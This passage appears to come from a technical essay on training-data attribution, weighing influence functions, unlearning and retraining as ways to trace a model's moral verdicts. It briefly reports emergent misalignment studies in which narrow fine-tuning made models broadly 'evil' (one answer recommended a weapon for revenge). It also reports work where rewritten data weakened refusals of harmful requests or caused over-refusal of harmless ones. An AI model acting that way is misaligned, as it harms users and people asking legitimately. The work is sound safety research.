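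Subtracting the controls to correct for style could remove part of a real effect. The conjecture is that the model answers differently because one prompt resembles scripture or philosophy and the other resembles a forum. If the model learned from forums to be lenient whenever someone tells a story in the first person, then style is how the forums' moral attitude affects the verdict. It is best to publish the profiles both with and without the correction, and to treat the corrected ones as the stricter test.

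### Tracing a direction instead of an answer

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tackle surface matching by changing the output measured. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for instance by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. If v is that direction and a(x) is the list of activations for a test text x, the new output is

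f_v = v · a(x)

Its gradient replaces ∇f, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. The score now estimates how much a training document strengthens the trait inside the model, rather than how much it raises the probability of one particular string.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. Another model rated how "evil" the results were from 0 to 100. The researchers then ranked the training examples by influence, removed those at the top or the bottom, and trained again.

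For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. With the insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset scored about 1, and the model trained on the selected examples scored roughly ten times as high. For flattery, Concept Influence again did better than ordinary influence functions, but a simpler method did best on the opinions and the medical advice. That method measures how far each training answer lies along v compared with the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning.

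One example shows the kind of matching the researchers wanted to avoid. Asked about revenge, a fine-tuned Qwen model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions selected groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence selected groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is a single answer, but the two methods also disagreed more broadly, with scores that had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

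The more accurate method takes barely longer than ordinary influence functions, at 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples against 1,161. A much faster filter, which ranks training examples by their own activations along v, took 57 seconds. It gave the best results when the researchers used real chat data instead of the artificial datasets. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. The filter failed on some data far from the trait, such as the mathematics problems. Its more basic flaw for a verdict pair is that it finds text resembling a concept without estimating how that text affected the model, so it can only help to choose candidates.

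To use Concept Influence on the wedding speech, the researcher would look for a direction that separates acts the model condemns from acts it permits, using many moral questions written in every style so that style should largely average out. Adding the direction to the model's activations should raise the log-odds of "wrong" on both prompts. If it doesn't, the direction is too weakly related to the verdict. The questions should come equally from all four strands, because a direction learned from sermons would probably give sermons higher scores when the researcher scores the corpus.

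## Running attribution over a pretraining corpus and what it costs

To score a document, the researcher has to compute its gradient, which takes about as much arithmetic as training on the document once. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus should therefore take roughly as much compute as pretraining, unless the researcher finds a shortcut.

Anthropic's 2023 study, which examined models of up to 52 billion parameters, reduced the computation in two ways. It used a word-overlap filter to pick candidate passages for each query, and it compressed the queries' gradients so that many queries could share one pass over a sample of the corpus. The filter could miss a sermon about honesty that shares few words with the wedding speech. Chang and colleagues searched all 160 billion tokens of a web corpus, without a filter, for the text that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method needs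 a lot of storage because it keeps 65,536 numbers for each passage. At two bytes per number, 365 million passages take up about 48 terabytes.

Both studies mostly looked for the passages behind particular outputs. Testing the conjecture about moral verdicts requires comparing whole bodies of text, and the closest completed study is *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

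### A map of social reasoning

Matlin and colleagues studied which parts of a corpus support a model's ability to reason about people. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and sorted the web pages and PDFs in its training corpus into 576 bins by WebOrganizer topic and format. The largest bin held over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so they drew up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5,678,621 documents and 10.5 billion tokens.

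The researchers traced four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge asks school science questions that take some reasoning. The other two, both from the MMLU collection, test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology (STEM). The researchers averaged the gradients of all the questions in a benchmark, used TrackStar to score every document against that average, and then averaged the scores within each bin.

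They averaged within bins because scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret. Across a wider set of tests, the document that appeared most often among the top scorers was a tutorial with adult content, which ranked highly on six tests, three of them about morality. Averaging n independent scores divides their random spread by √n. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the average of 10,000 documents has a standard error of 0.002, small enough to detect an average influence of 0.01. In the smallest bin, which has 436 documents, the standard error is about 0.01, so the same influence would be too small to distinguish from noise.

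Finally, the researchers converted the bin averages for each benchmark to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a bin lies above or below the average bin. This puts the four benchmarks on one scale, but zero now marks the average bin instead of zero influence, so a bin with a negative z-score could still have a slightly positive influence. In a verdict pair, the sign of the influence shows whether a bin favours "wrong" or "permissible", so a study of moral verdicts should also report the unstandardised averages.

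SocialIQA had by far the most unusual profile. *Capabilibara* (2026), HCAI-Lab's guide to its results, reports correlations of 0.21 or less between SocialIQA and the other three benchmarks, which correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. (The paper's first version gave 0.53 as the lower end of that range in some places.) Social-science knowledge therefore looked much more like STEM than like social reasoning. The knowledge and science benchmarks got their strongest support from technical documentation, and SocialIQA got its strongest support from customer support pages, FAQs and other conversational formats. The bin for questions and answers about social life, which is the closest to the advice strand, ranked ninth of 576 for SocialIQA.

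The Literature × Customer Support bin stands out with a z-score of +16.0 for SocialIQA. Matlin and colleagues report negative scores for the same bin on social-science knowledge (−7.3), STEM knowledge (−5.8) and ARC-Challenge (−1.9). Despite its label, the bin consists largely of short questions and answers about books, like those a book club might post.

A score of 16 is extreme enough to affect the whole comparison. The squares of 576 z-scores add up to 576, and 16² is 256, so this bin alone accounts for 44% of the variation in the SocialIQA profile. When I recalculate from the first version's figures without it, SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks rise from 0.06–0.22 to about 0.35 or slightly more. Social reasoning still stands apart, but less so. Matlin and colleagues say that the effect isn't driven by one bin, but this bin accounts for much of its size. A moral study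 should rerun its comparison without the most extreme bin, and someone should read a sample of that bin to check that it isn't mostly one website's template.

### Making the model forget

A high score is only an estimate, so Matlin and colleagues tested theirs by unlearning. They trained a small add-on that made the base model worse at predicting chosen documents but kept it good at predicting others. They stopped training once the model predicted the chosen documents no better than scrambled versions of the same text.

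For each of the 24 topics, one run made the model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark, and a separate run made it forget random documents from the same topic. Three repetitions gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. On SocialIQA, where the original model scored 80.3%, forgetting the influential documents lowered the score by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting random ones did (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2).

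Results were much weaker on the other benchmarks. The extra damage was 0.20 points for STEM knowledge, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.17 points for social-science knowledge, which was not statistically significant. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did 0.26 points less damage than forgetting random ones. Hardly anything the researchers removed affected ARC-Challenge, so there was little damage for the scores to predict.

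The random sets also contained 200 documents according to the paper's first version, but 1,000 according to HCAI-Lab. If the second figure is right, the SocialIQA result is more impressive, because 200 well-chosen documents did more damage than five times as many random ones. The failures elsewhere would also be less telling, because their larger size gave the random sets an advantage.

The experiment tested topics rather than bins, so it never isolated the book-club pages. A larger sweep removed 2,000 documents per topic but used only documents of at least 512 tokens. The book-club pages average 245 words, so most were probably too short to qualify. The sweep also gives an idea of the noise, since removing Religion hurt STEM knowledge the most, by 1.3 points, for no obvious reason.

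A further test is more worrying for anyone planning a moral study. The researchers made the model forget documents about social life, then tested whether it could understand hints, notice social blunders and explain why people in stories say things they don't mean. After subtracting the effect of a control run, accuracy fell by 12 points on the main measure and 24 on another. Forgetting social life did more damage than forgetting any other topic, but attribution had ranked it only in the middle. Across all 24 topics, the ranking by influence had almost no correlation with the ranking by damage.

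### Four moral tests

In an appendix to the study, the researchers apply the same method to questions about morality. MMLU's moral and humanities questions are multiple-choice exam questions. ETHICS tests judgments about everyday acts, duties and character; the researchers excluded its questions about justice, on which the model did worse than chance. MORABLES tests whether a model can identify the moral of a fable, and MoralExceptQA tests whether it can judge when breaking a rule is acceptable. The last column shows how many of each test's 20 most supportive bins come from the topics nearest to scripture, law and advice.

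| Test | Questions | Accuracy (chance) | Most supportive bin | Religion, Crime & Law, Social Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU moral and humanities | 1,652 | 53.3% (25%) | Literature × Customer Support | 0, 2, 0 |
| ETHICS without justice | 17,263 | 56.6% (50%) | Industrial × Documentation | 0, 2, 0 |
| MORABLES | 709 | 26.0% (20%) | Politics × Legal Notices | 0, 2, 0 |
| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 63.5% (50%) | Social Life × Documentation | 0, 0, 3 |

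Religion is missing from all four lists, and so is Literature × Academic Writing, where most philosophy papers would probably fall. This is little evidence that models don't learn morality from scripture or philosophy, because each topic has only 24 of the 576 bins and by chance would supply, on average, less than one of the top 20.

The design also couldn't have detected moral traditions. Matlin and colleagues measured how documents affect the probability of the correct answer, which in a test such as ETHICS is "wrong" for some acts and "permissible" for others. Averaging the gradients over all the questions largely cancels the opposing pushes towards these two verdicts and leaves whatever helps with every question, including knowing how to take the test.

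Text in the legal bins apparently helps the model with multiple-choice tests in general, not just moral ones. Crime & Law × Documentation has an average z-score of 2.41 across twelve social and moral tests and 2.34 on the science benchmarks that served as controls. The first score alone looks like support for a legal strand, but adding non-moral controls to a verdict pair would remove nearly all of this apparent influence.

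Of the four moral tests, MoralExceptQA is the closest to a set of verdicts, and its profile looks least like those of the science tests. Its two most supportive bins are about social life. But it has only 148 questions, and its top bin contains only 436 documents. The researchers treat it as secondary evidence, and they ran no unlearning experiment on any of the four tests. The result is a reason to study advice and everyday social writing more closely, with a design that separates the two verdicts.

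### Average influence and total influence

Sampling the same number of documents from every bin shows the influence of a typical document of each kind, but not how much each kind contributed to the finished model. A kind's total influence is its average score multiplied by the number of such documents the model trained on, counting repeats.

The table uses invented numbers for the request for advice about the wedding speech. The last column estimates each strand's contribution to the log-odds of "wrong" by dividing the strand's total by the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's mix, as the influence formula requires.

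| Strand | Documents in training | Average score | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 0.2 million | 500 | 0.03 |
| Scripture | 4 million | 100 | 0.10 |
| Law | 5 million | 10 | 0.01 |
| Advice | 40 million | −30 | −0.31 |

On average, a philosophy paper has five times the influence of a scriptural text and almost 17 times that of an advice thread. But there are so few philosophy papers that their total influence is less than a tenth of the advice threads' total. A map of average influence per document would show philosophy as the main source of the model's views on white lies, even though removing all the philosophy papers would barely change the model's answer.

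The book-club bin, for example, contains about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens, out of 2.1 trillion tokens in the labelled part of the corpus. Academic writing about science and technology has about 30,000 times as many tokens. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by their number of tokens, technical and tutorial text replaced the book-club pages as the largest positive contributor to SocialIQA. This is only a rough check, because TrackStar's scores are unit-normalised.

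A researcher needs totals, calculated from unnormalised scores, to say that most of the support for "permissible" came from advice forums. Averages are enough to say that scripture matters more for the bare question than for the request for advice, because the number of scriptural documents is the same for both prompts and cancels out of the ratio.

### Where the computing time goes

The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) on Nvidia H200s. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $110,000. The table gives the time for each phase, and the total is slightly higher than the sum because the researchers rounded up.

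| Phase | GPU-hours | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling documents by topic and format | 8,000 | Documents labelled |
| Computing document gradients | 20,000 | Documents scored |
| Computing gradients for the test questions | 20 | Number of questions |
| Estimating curvature from 100,000 documents | 192 | Almost nothing |
| Trial runs | 1,500 | Almost nothing |
| Unlearning | 6,000 | Topics, benchmarks and repetitions tested |
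| Testing the resulting models | 500 | Number of models tested |

Olmo 3's mix of about 6 trillion tokens is roughly 570 times as large as the sample. Computing document gradients for the whole mix would take about 11 million GPU-hours at the same speed. Only this step grows with the number of documents scored, since the labelling already covered the entire corpus, so multiplying the total GPU-hours by 570 gives a large overestimate of 21 million. For comparison, Ettinger and colleagues' figures imply that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took at most about 1.2 million GPU-hours.

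Removing duplicates saves more compute. A page that appears seven times in the mix has the same gradient each time, so the researcher can score it once and multiply by seven. Without repeats, the labelled documents contain 2.1 trillion tokens, which would take about 4 million GPU-hours to score.

Better software could reduce this much further. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a well-tuned program can run about 400 trillion operations per second on one of these processors. At that speed, the gradients for the sample would have taken about 300 GPU-hours instead of 20,000. The project needed a separate gradient for every document, which is less efficient than processing documents in batches, and it used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the usual 16-bit. Attribution may never be as efficient as ordinary training, but a gap of more than sixtyfold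 suggests that these estimates reflect the software of 2026 more than any basic limit. If someone closed the gap completely, scoring all 2.1 trillion tokens would take about 60,000 GPU-hours, less than twice what this project used.

### A cheaper test of moral verdicts

A researcher could test the conjecture without scoring the whole corpus, by scoring 100,000 documents from each of the four strands, plus a random sample for comparison. At the project's speed, 400,000 documents of average length would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,000. Labeling documents by strand would cost extra, since the existing labels cover only topic and format. The researcher could then estimate each strand's total by multiplying its average score by its size in the full corpus, without computing more gradients.

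Reusing stored gradients means that extra questions take little compute. Matlin and colleagues did this with Bergson, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026). The more than 17,000 questions in the project's main benchmarks took only 20 GPU-hours. Adding a verdict pair with forty control questions would take almost no compute, so cost is no reason to leave out the controls.

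HCAI-Lab lists the stored gradients among its public files. With about 44 gigabytes of data, a researcher could run a first version of the moral test on a single machine. Three features of the files limit what it could show:

- The sample has at most 10,000 documents from Literature × Academic Writing, and few of those will be about ethics.
- The researchers appear to have cut long documents off after 1,024 tokens. Academic papers in the sample run to several thousand words, so the gradient for a philosophy paper might cover its introduction and miss its conclusion.
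- The gradients are unit-normalised, so they can't give a strand's total influence.

A null result from these files would therefore mean little, while a clear difference between strands would justify paying for new gradients.

Ettinger and colleagues provide a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining mix, which can be used for a test that keeps the corpus's natural proportions. Scoring it would take about 290,000 GPU-hours at the project's speed and 4,400 at the speed of well-tuned training. Using a smaller model would also reduce the computation, which falls with the number of parameters. The smallest Olmicro model would need about a twenty-fifth as much as the 7-billion-parameter model, but a null result from such a small model would be hard to interpret.

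### Models with private training data

The parameters and training data of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private, so only their developers, or people they give access to, can run this test on them. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) notes that most attempts to trace an ability through a model's entire training data were made inside large labs that don't release that data. Such a lab could easily afford the test. It could publish average scores for each strand, as Matlin and colleagues did for their bins, without revealing any documents, although outsiders would have to trust its labels.

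With an open-weight model, outsiders can compute gradients for any text but can't confirm that the model trained on it. Matlin and colleagues point out that an earlier unlearning study had to use substitute datasets for this reason, and these may differ from the model's training data. A public collection of sermons could receive a high attribution score for a verdict even if the developer had filtered all of it out of the training data.

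A researcher can't assume that a map of one model applies to another. The revised version of the study repeats the experiments on two other open-data models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, each with 7 billion parameters and its own corpus. Making the models forget influential documents again did selective damage, but different bins mattered for each corpus. If the sources of social reasoning vary that much between three models of the same size, a finding that Olmo 3 learned to excuse white lies from advice forums would be weak evidence about where a commercial chatbot learned to do so.

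## Testing influence scores by removing data and retraining

The obvious way to check an influence score is to change the training data, retrain the model and see how it changes. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with small models to find out how often influence scores identify the text responsible for something a model learned.

### Can the scores find a known source?

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed English. For each of four grammatical patterns, they used a parser to find the sentences containing the pattern and trained a second model without them. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation nearby. The largest model trained on all the text identified the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs. The model trained without the pattern did so in 54%, close to the 50%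 expected from guessing. Most of the full model's ability to handle the pattern therefore came from the removed sentences, so accurate influence scores should be high for them.

The researchers treated facts the same way. To isolate the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed sentences that named both places, and sentences that named only one if that name was not too common.

They then ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect version of it. The table shows how many of the top ten contained the pattern, or named both halves of the fact. It compares the best result from gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with the result from BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses.

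| What the model learned | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation ("anymore") | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on the mixed corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

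BM25 presumably gets a perfect score on "himself" because the two test sentences differ only in that word, which a word search finds easily. Matching on the differing word hurts BM25 on facts. If the two sentences are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the comparison favors any sentence that mentions France, even if it doesn't mention Paris. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct version. For a moral verdict, the two answers differ only in "wrong" and "permissible", so a BM25 baseline should search for the words of the whole prompt.

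K-FAC was the most consistent influence method, but even its results for facts look poor. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences named both entities, while 66% named just one. Some of the sentences that named one entity may be real influences, since a model can learn to favour "France" as an answer from sentences that never mention Paris. Counting only the expected sentences as hits means that any unexpected source is scored as a mistake, even if it did influence the model.

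Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether sentences that don't contain a grammatical pattern affect how well a model learns it. They trained five small models on English Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for its influence on 15 patterns. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch. For every pattern and in all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

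Removing a pattern's own influential sentences weakened it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's influential sentences weakened it by 0.3. Low precision in the first study therefore doesn't mean that the scores are mostly noise.

A moral study would rely on averages over thousands of documents, not on the ten highest-scoring ones. Sindlinger and colleagues found that sentences with the pattern had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus in the large majority of their comparisons. The exceptions included "himself" under K-FAC, so a good method and a large sample don't guarantee this result. The researchers trained only one model for each corpus size and computed scores for a sample of 5 million sentences.

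### Verdicts may not have a removable source

Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that met two conditions. A program had to be able to find and remove the text containing the pattern, and the model had to learn the pattern from particular examples rather than work it out from a combination of other things. If either condition fails, there is no known source to check the scores against.

Removing data and retraining gave mixed results even for facts. Removing the relevant sentences from the mixed corpus made the model lose only 52 facts, fewer than half of those it had learned. The model also gained some facts. Removing Warsaw, for instance, let it pick Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because Warsaw was no longer a tempting wrong answer.

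Moral verdicts are probably worse on both counts. A parser can find "himself", but no program can find every text that teaches a reader to excuse a kind lie. Tactful characters do well in novels, and a film reviewer may praise a father for hiding bad news from his children. Removing all scripture, law, advice and philosophy from the training data would leave these texts in place.

A verdict may also not depend on any particular examples. A model could learn from obituaries that people value kindness, from business news that they resent deceit, and from children's stories that intentions count. It could then excuse the lie about the wedding speech even if its training data contained no judgment of a similar lie. Removing any one of these sources might change the verdict little, because the others would make up for it.

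Removing a strand of the training data is easier than removing a moral attitude. A researcher can delete the documents labelled as scripture, without having to find every condemnation of lying, then retrain the model and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the influence scores for that verdict can't be checked this way.

### Why a score and a retrained model can disagree

Even where a verdict has a removable source, influence functions may estimate something other than the effect of removing it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted one random training example at a time, retrained, and compared the results with the influence scores. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was −0.55 for a simple network that classified handwritten digits and 0.09 for a deeper one.

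The researchers traced the disagreement to five causes. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the influence formula starts from the finished model. The damping term holds the parameters near their old values. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from further training. The other two causes had much smaller effects. The formula treats the model's response as linear, and the inverse Hessian is computed only approximately.

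Influence functions therefore answer a different question fairly accurately. In the notation of the earlier derivation, they approximate the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(zᵢ; θ, θ*) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²

where D measures how far the model's prediction on document zᵢ has moved from what it was, and ε is 1/n for removing z. The second term makes the model worse at z, and the other two are the earlier penalty for changing its predictions and parameters. When Bae and colleagues computed this directly, its correlation with the influence scores was 0.98 for the simple network and 0.81 for the deeper one.

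The formula describes how a finished model would respond to a small change in its training data. The conjecture about moral verdicts concerns how the model came to have them, which is closer to what retraining measures. This difference matters more for a whole strand of data than for one document. As Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply, and so did the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished model. Adding up scores over millions of forum threads to predict the effect of removing them all goes well beyond the small changes the method assumes.

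Methods that follow the model through training avoid some of these problems but have their own. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that such methods usually assume plain gradient descent, while developers train nearly all modern models with the AdamW optimizer. Accounting for AdamW in a GPT-2 model raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. The predictions were worse with larger learning rates and with more training after the document being scored, so text from early in pretraining would be the hardest to score.

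#### Scores that change from run to run

Training is partly random, and this randomness affects influence scores. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier twice, changing only the order of two images of the same class between runs. One image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

Panda and colleagues propose treating influence as a hypothesis test. The researcher trains many models with a set of documents and many without it, then asks how easily the two sets of outcomes can be told apart. If both sets form bell curves of the same width, a single number μ measures this, the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A μ of 0.2 means the curves almost coincide, and a μ of 5 means they barely overlap. They also found a way to estimate μ from a single run.

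Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues write in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, even with a fixed random seed, deleting a few documents can change when every later document appears in training. Small differences early in training can then lead to quite different final parameters. They argue that influence functions predict how the whole spread of possible models would shift better than they predict one particular retrained model. A fair test of the scores should therefore compare averages over several runs.

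#### Methods that rank documents differently

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods fall into families based on whether they use gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings or word overlap. Rankings from different families had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it passed 65% only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

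Scores from plain gradient similarity and from the version with the Hessian had a negligible rank correlation, yet each method could predict the other's choices well. This may be partly because the prediction test fits a weight for each question, so an exactly reversed ranking gets a perfect score. Such a reversal would be harmless in a search for relevant documents, but in a moral study it would turn support for "wrong" into support for "permissible".

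A researcher can retrain the model without scripture and compare the actual change in the verdict with the change each method predicted. This test is needed because comparing the methods with one another can't show which is right. The methods may also agree more closely on averages over a strand than on single documents.

### Training without scripture and without forums

For the wedding speech, the decisive test is to train four sets of models: one on the full corpus, one without scripture, one without advice forums, and one without a random sample of other documents. The random sample should be as large as the larger of the two strands, to show the largest effect that losing text alone could have. Dai and colleagues' matching for length and vocabulary is worth copying.

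Several choices could spoil the comparison:

- Every model should train on the same number of tokens. The researcher fills each gap with more text from the rest of the corpus, because a model with less training may be less sure of everything.
- Documents that mix scripture and advice, such as the churchgoer's comment, should go in both removal conditions. Otherwise a "corpus without scripture" would still contain Bible verses in forum threads.
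- The baseline should be new models trained on the full corpus, and not the model in which the researcher found the verdict pair. The researcher chose that pair because its log-odds were extreme, and they will tend to be less extreme in any retrained model, even with nothing removed.
- The pair has to be stable in the full-corpus models from every seed. If some seeds give "wrong" to both prompts, there is no contradiction to explain.

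The table gives invented log-odds of "wrong", averaged over five seeds, for two possible results.

| Training corpus | Clean result: bare question | Clean result: request for advice | Null result: bare question | Null result: request for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Without scripture | 0.4 | −2.4 | 2.3 | −2.4 |
| Without advice forums | 2.6 | −0.3 | 2.4 | −2.3 |
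| Without a random sample | 2.4 | −2.4 | 2.4 | −2.4 |

In the clean result, removing scripture lowers the log-odds of "wrong" on the bare question by 2.0 compared with removing random text, and doesn't change them on the request for advice. If "wrong" and "permissible" are the only answers, the probability of "wrong" on the bare question falls from 92% to 60%. Removing the forums raises the log-odds on the request by 2.1 and changes them on the bare question by only 0.2. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. They look for cases where one brain injury impairs speech but not memory and another does the reverse, because a general loss of ability can't explain both.

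A single dissociation would be much weaker evidence. If removing scripture changed the model's answer to the bare question and removing forums changed nothing, that answer might just be more sensitive to removing data. If removing the forums instead raised the log-odds by 1.5 on both prompts, that would mean forums make the model more lenient in general, which wouldn't explain why it answers the two prompts differently.

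A shift has to be judged against how much the models vary between seeds. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of five models has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5), or about 0.19. A shift of 2.0 is about ten times that, but the shift of 0.2 on the bare question is indistinguishable from noise. Five is also the smallest number of seeds for which a simple test on matched pairs of models can reach the usual 5% significance level. The test requires the removal to lower the log-odds in every pair. If the removal does nothing, the chance of that is 1 in 32 with five pairs and 1 in 16 with four.

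A null result from five seeds can rule out a shift of 1.0, but not a shift of 0.1. In the previous section's invented totals, scripture contributes 0.10 to the log-odds on the request for advice. The researcher would need about 72 seeds per condition for an effect of that size to be twice the standard error. Averaging over many verdict pairs would help, as long as the noise isn't the same for all of them.

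Kantian essays might condemn the same lies as scripture, in which case a model trained without one could still learn the verdict "wrong" from the other. Removing either source alone would then change little, while removing both would change a lot. A researcher who finds no effect from removing each source separately should remove both and retrain before concluding that neither matters.

A model trained without forum text may handle the request for advice badly because the prose is unfamiliar. To control for style, the researcher can instead remove an equal amount of forum text about car repairs and cooking, leaving the advice threads in. If the verdict moves just as far, the model needed exposure to forum prose and may have learned its leniency elsewhere.

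The steps above test the conjecture. To test the scores as well, the researcher removes the highest-scoring documents within a strand, then separately removes random documents from the same strand, and compares the effects. Dai and colleagues chose their sentences using one set of test pairs and measured the damage on another, and a moral study should do the same with its verdict pairs. Otherwise the scores might pick out text that affects only the cases used to choose it, such as those about weddings.

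### Rewriting the verdicts and keeping the style

Deleting the advice forums removes their verdicts, slang and stories together, whereas rewriting them can change the verdicts and leave the rest intact. In a thread about a white lie, for example, the rewrite would change the commenters' verdict on the liar from "did nothing wrong" to "out of line" while keeping each comment's tone and approximate length.

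Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a simpler edit of this kind. Their models identified whom a pronoun referred to more accurately when its gender matched the stereotype of a profession. In training documents that mentioned those professions, the researchers swapped the stereotyped pronouns for the opposite gender and changed nothing else. Models trained on the edited text had a smaller gap in accuracy. Changing a moral verdict takes more editing than changing a pronoun because the reasons given for the verdict have to change too.

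The best evidence on rewriting training examples comes from fine-tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to change how often models decline to answer unanswerable questions. It used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers could either raise or lower how often the models declined, and worked better than rewriting the answers to random questions.

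The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. These are the model's scores on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. Higher scores are safer. "Selected" means the examples whose influence most favoured refusal.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
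| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Rewriting the examples that, according to their influence scores, taught refusal did far more damage than rewriting random ones, so the scores were informative. Deleting the same examples did slightly less damage than deleting random ones, so the scores would have looked worthless if deletion had been the only test. On another test of harmful requests, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, with results of 0.346 and 0.334 respectively, down from a baseline of 0.792.

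Rewriting doesn't prove that the original text was the source, however, because it adds the opposite message as well as removing the original one. If a strand's effect is proportional to its verdicts, reversing them should move the log-odds twice as far as deleting them. But a reversed verdict could also move a model that had learned nothing from the original. Luo and colleagues say that the effect of rewriting does not test what the influence formula predicts. For the conjecture, rewriting is useful mainly alongside deletion.

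A moral version needs three rewritten corpora. In the first, a language model paraphrases the advice threads that judge lies but keeps their verdicts, to isolate the effect of paraphrasing. In the second, it reverses those verdicts. In the third, it reverses the verdicts on lying in scripture and leaves the forums unchanged. Suppose the log-odds on the request for advice are −2.4 after paraphrasing and 0.8 after the forum verdicts are reversed, while the bare question stays at 2.4. The model's verdict on the request then depends on what forum users conclude, and the forum style alone isn't enough to make it lenient. If the log-odds stay near −2.4 after the reversal, style or some other body of text is the better explanation.

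Religious texts are harder to reverse than forum posts. A sermon that praises lying may no longer sound like a sermon, and a Bible that commands false witness would contradict thousands of other texts that quote it. The researcher should probably leave the Bible unchanged and rewrite sermons and commentary, using the story of the midwives who deceived Pharaoh as the model for a religious defence of a kind lie.

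Missed documents are a problem for both strands. If the classifier finds only 60% of the threads that excuse white lies, the model will still learn the old verdict from the other 40%. The researcher also has to watch for side effects. When Luo and colleagues strengthened refusals in the selected examples, the model's score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Similarly, a model trained on censorious forums might start condemning harmless acts, such as misspelling an invitation, and the control questions would reveal this.

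### Cheaper ways to change a model's past

Training on each of the four corpora with five seeds takes twenty runs. The table gives their estimated cost, based on the previous section's figures for well-tuned training and the price of a GPU-hour. The figure for unlearning comes from the average cost of a run in the Olmo 3 project.

| Method | Model and training text | GPU-hours for 20 runs | Approximate cost |
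|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 7 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens | 3.4 million | $10 million |
| Retraining from scratch | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 8,300 | $25,000 |
| Continued training | 7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 5,800 | $17,500 |
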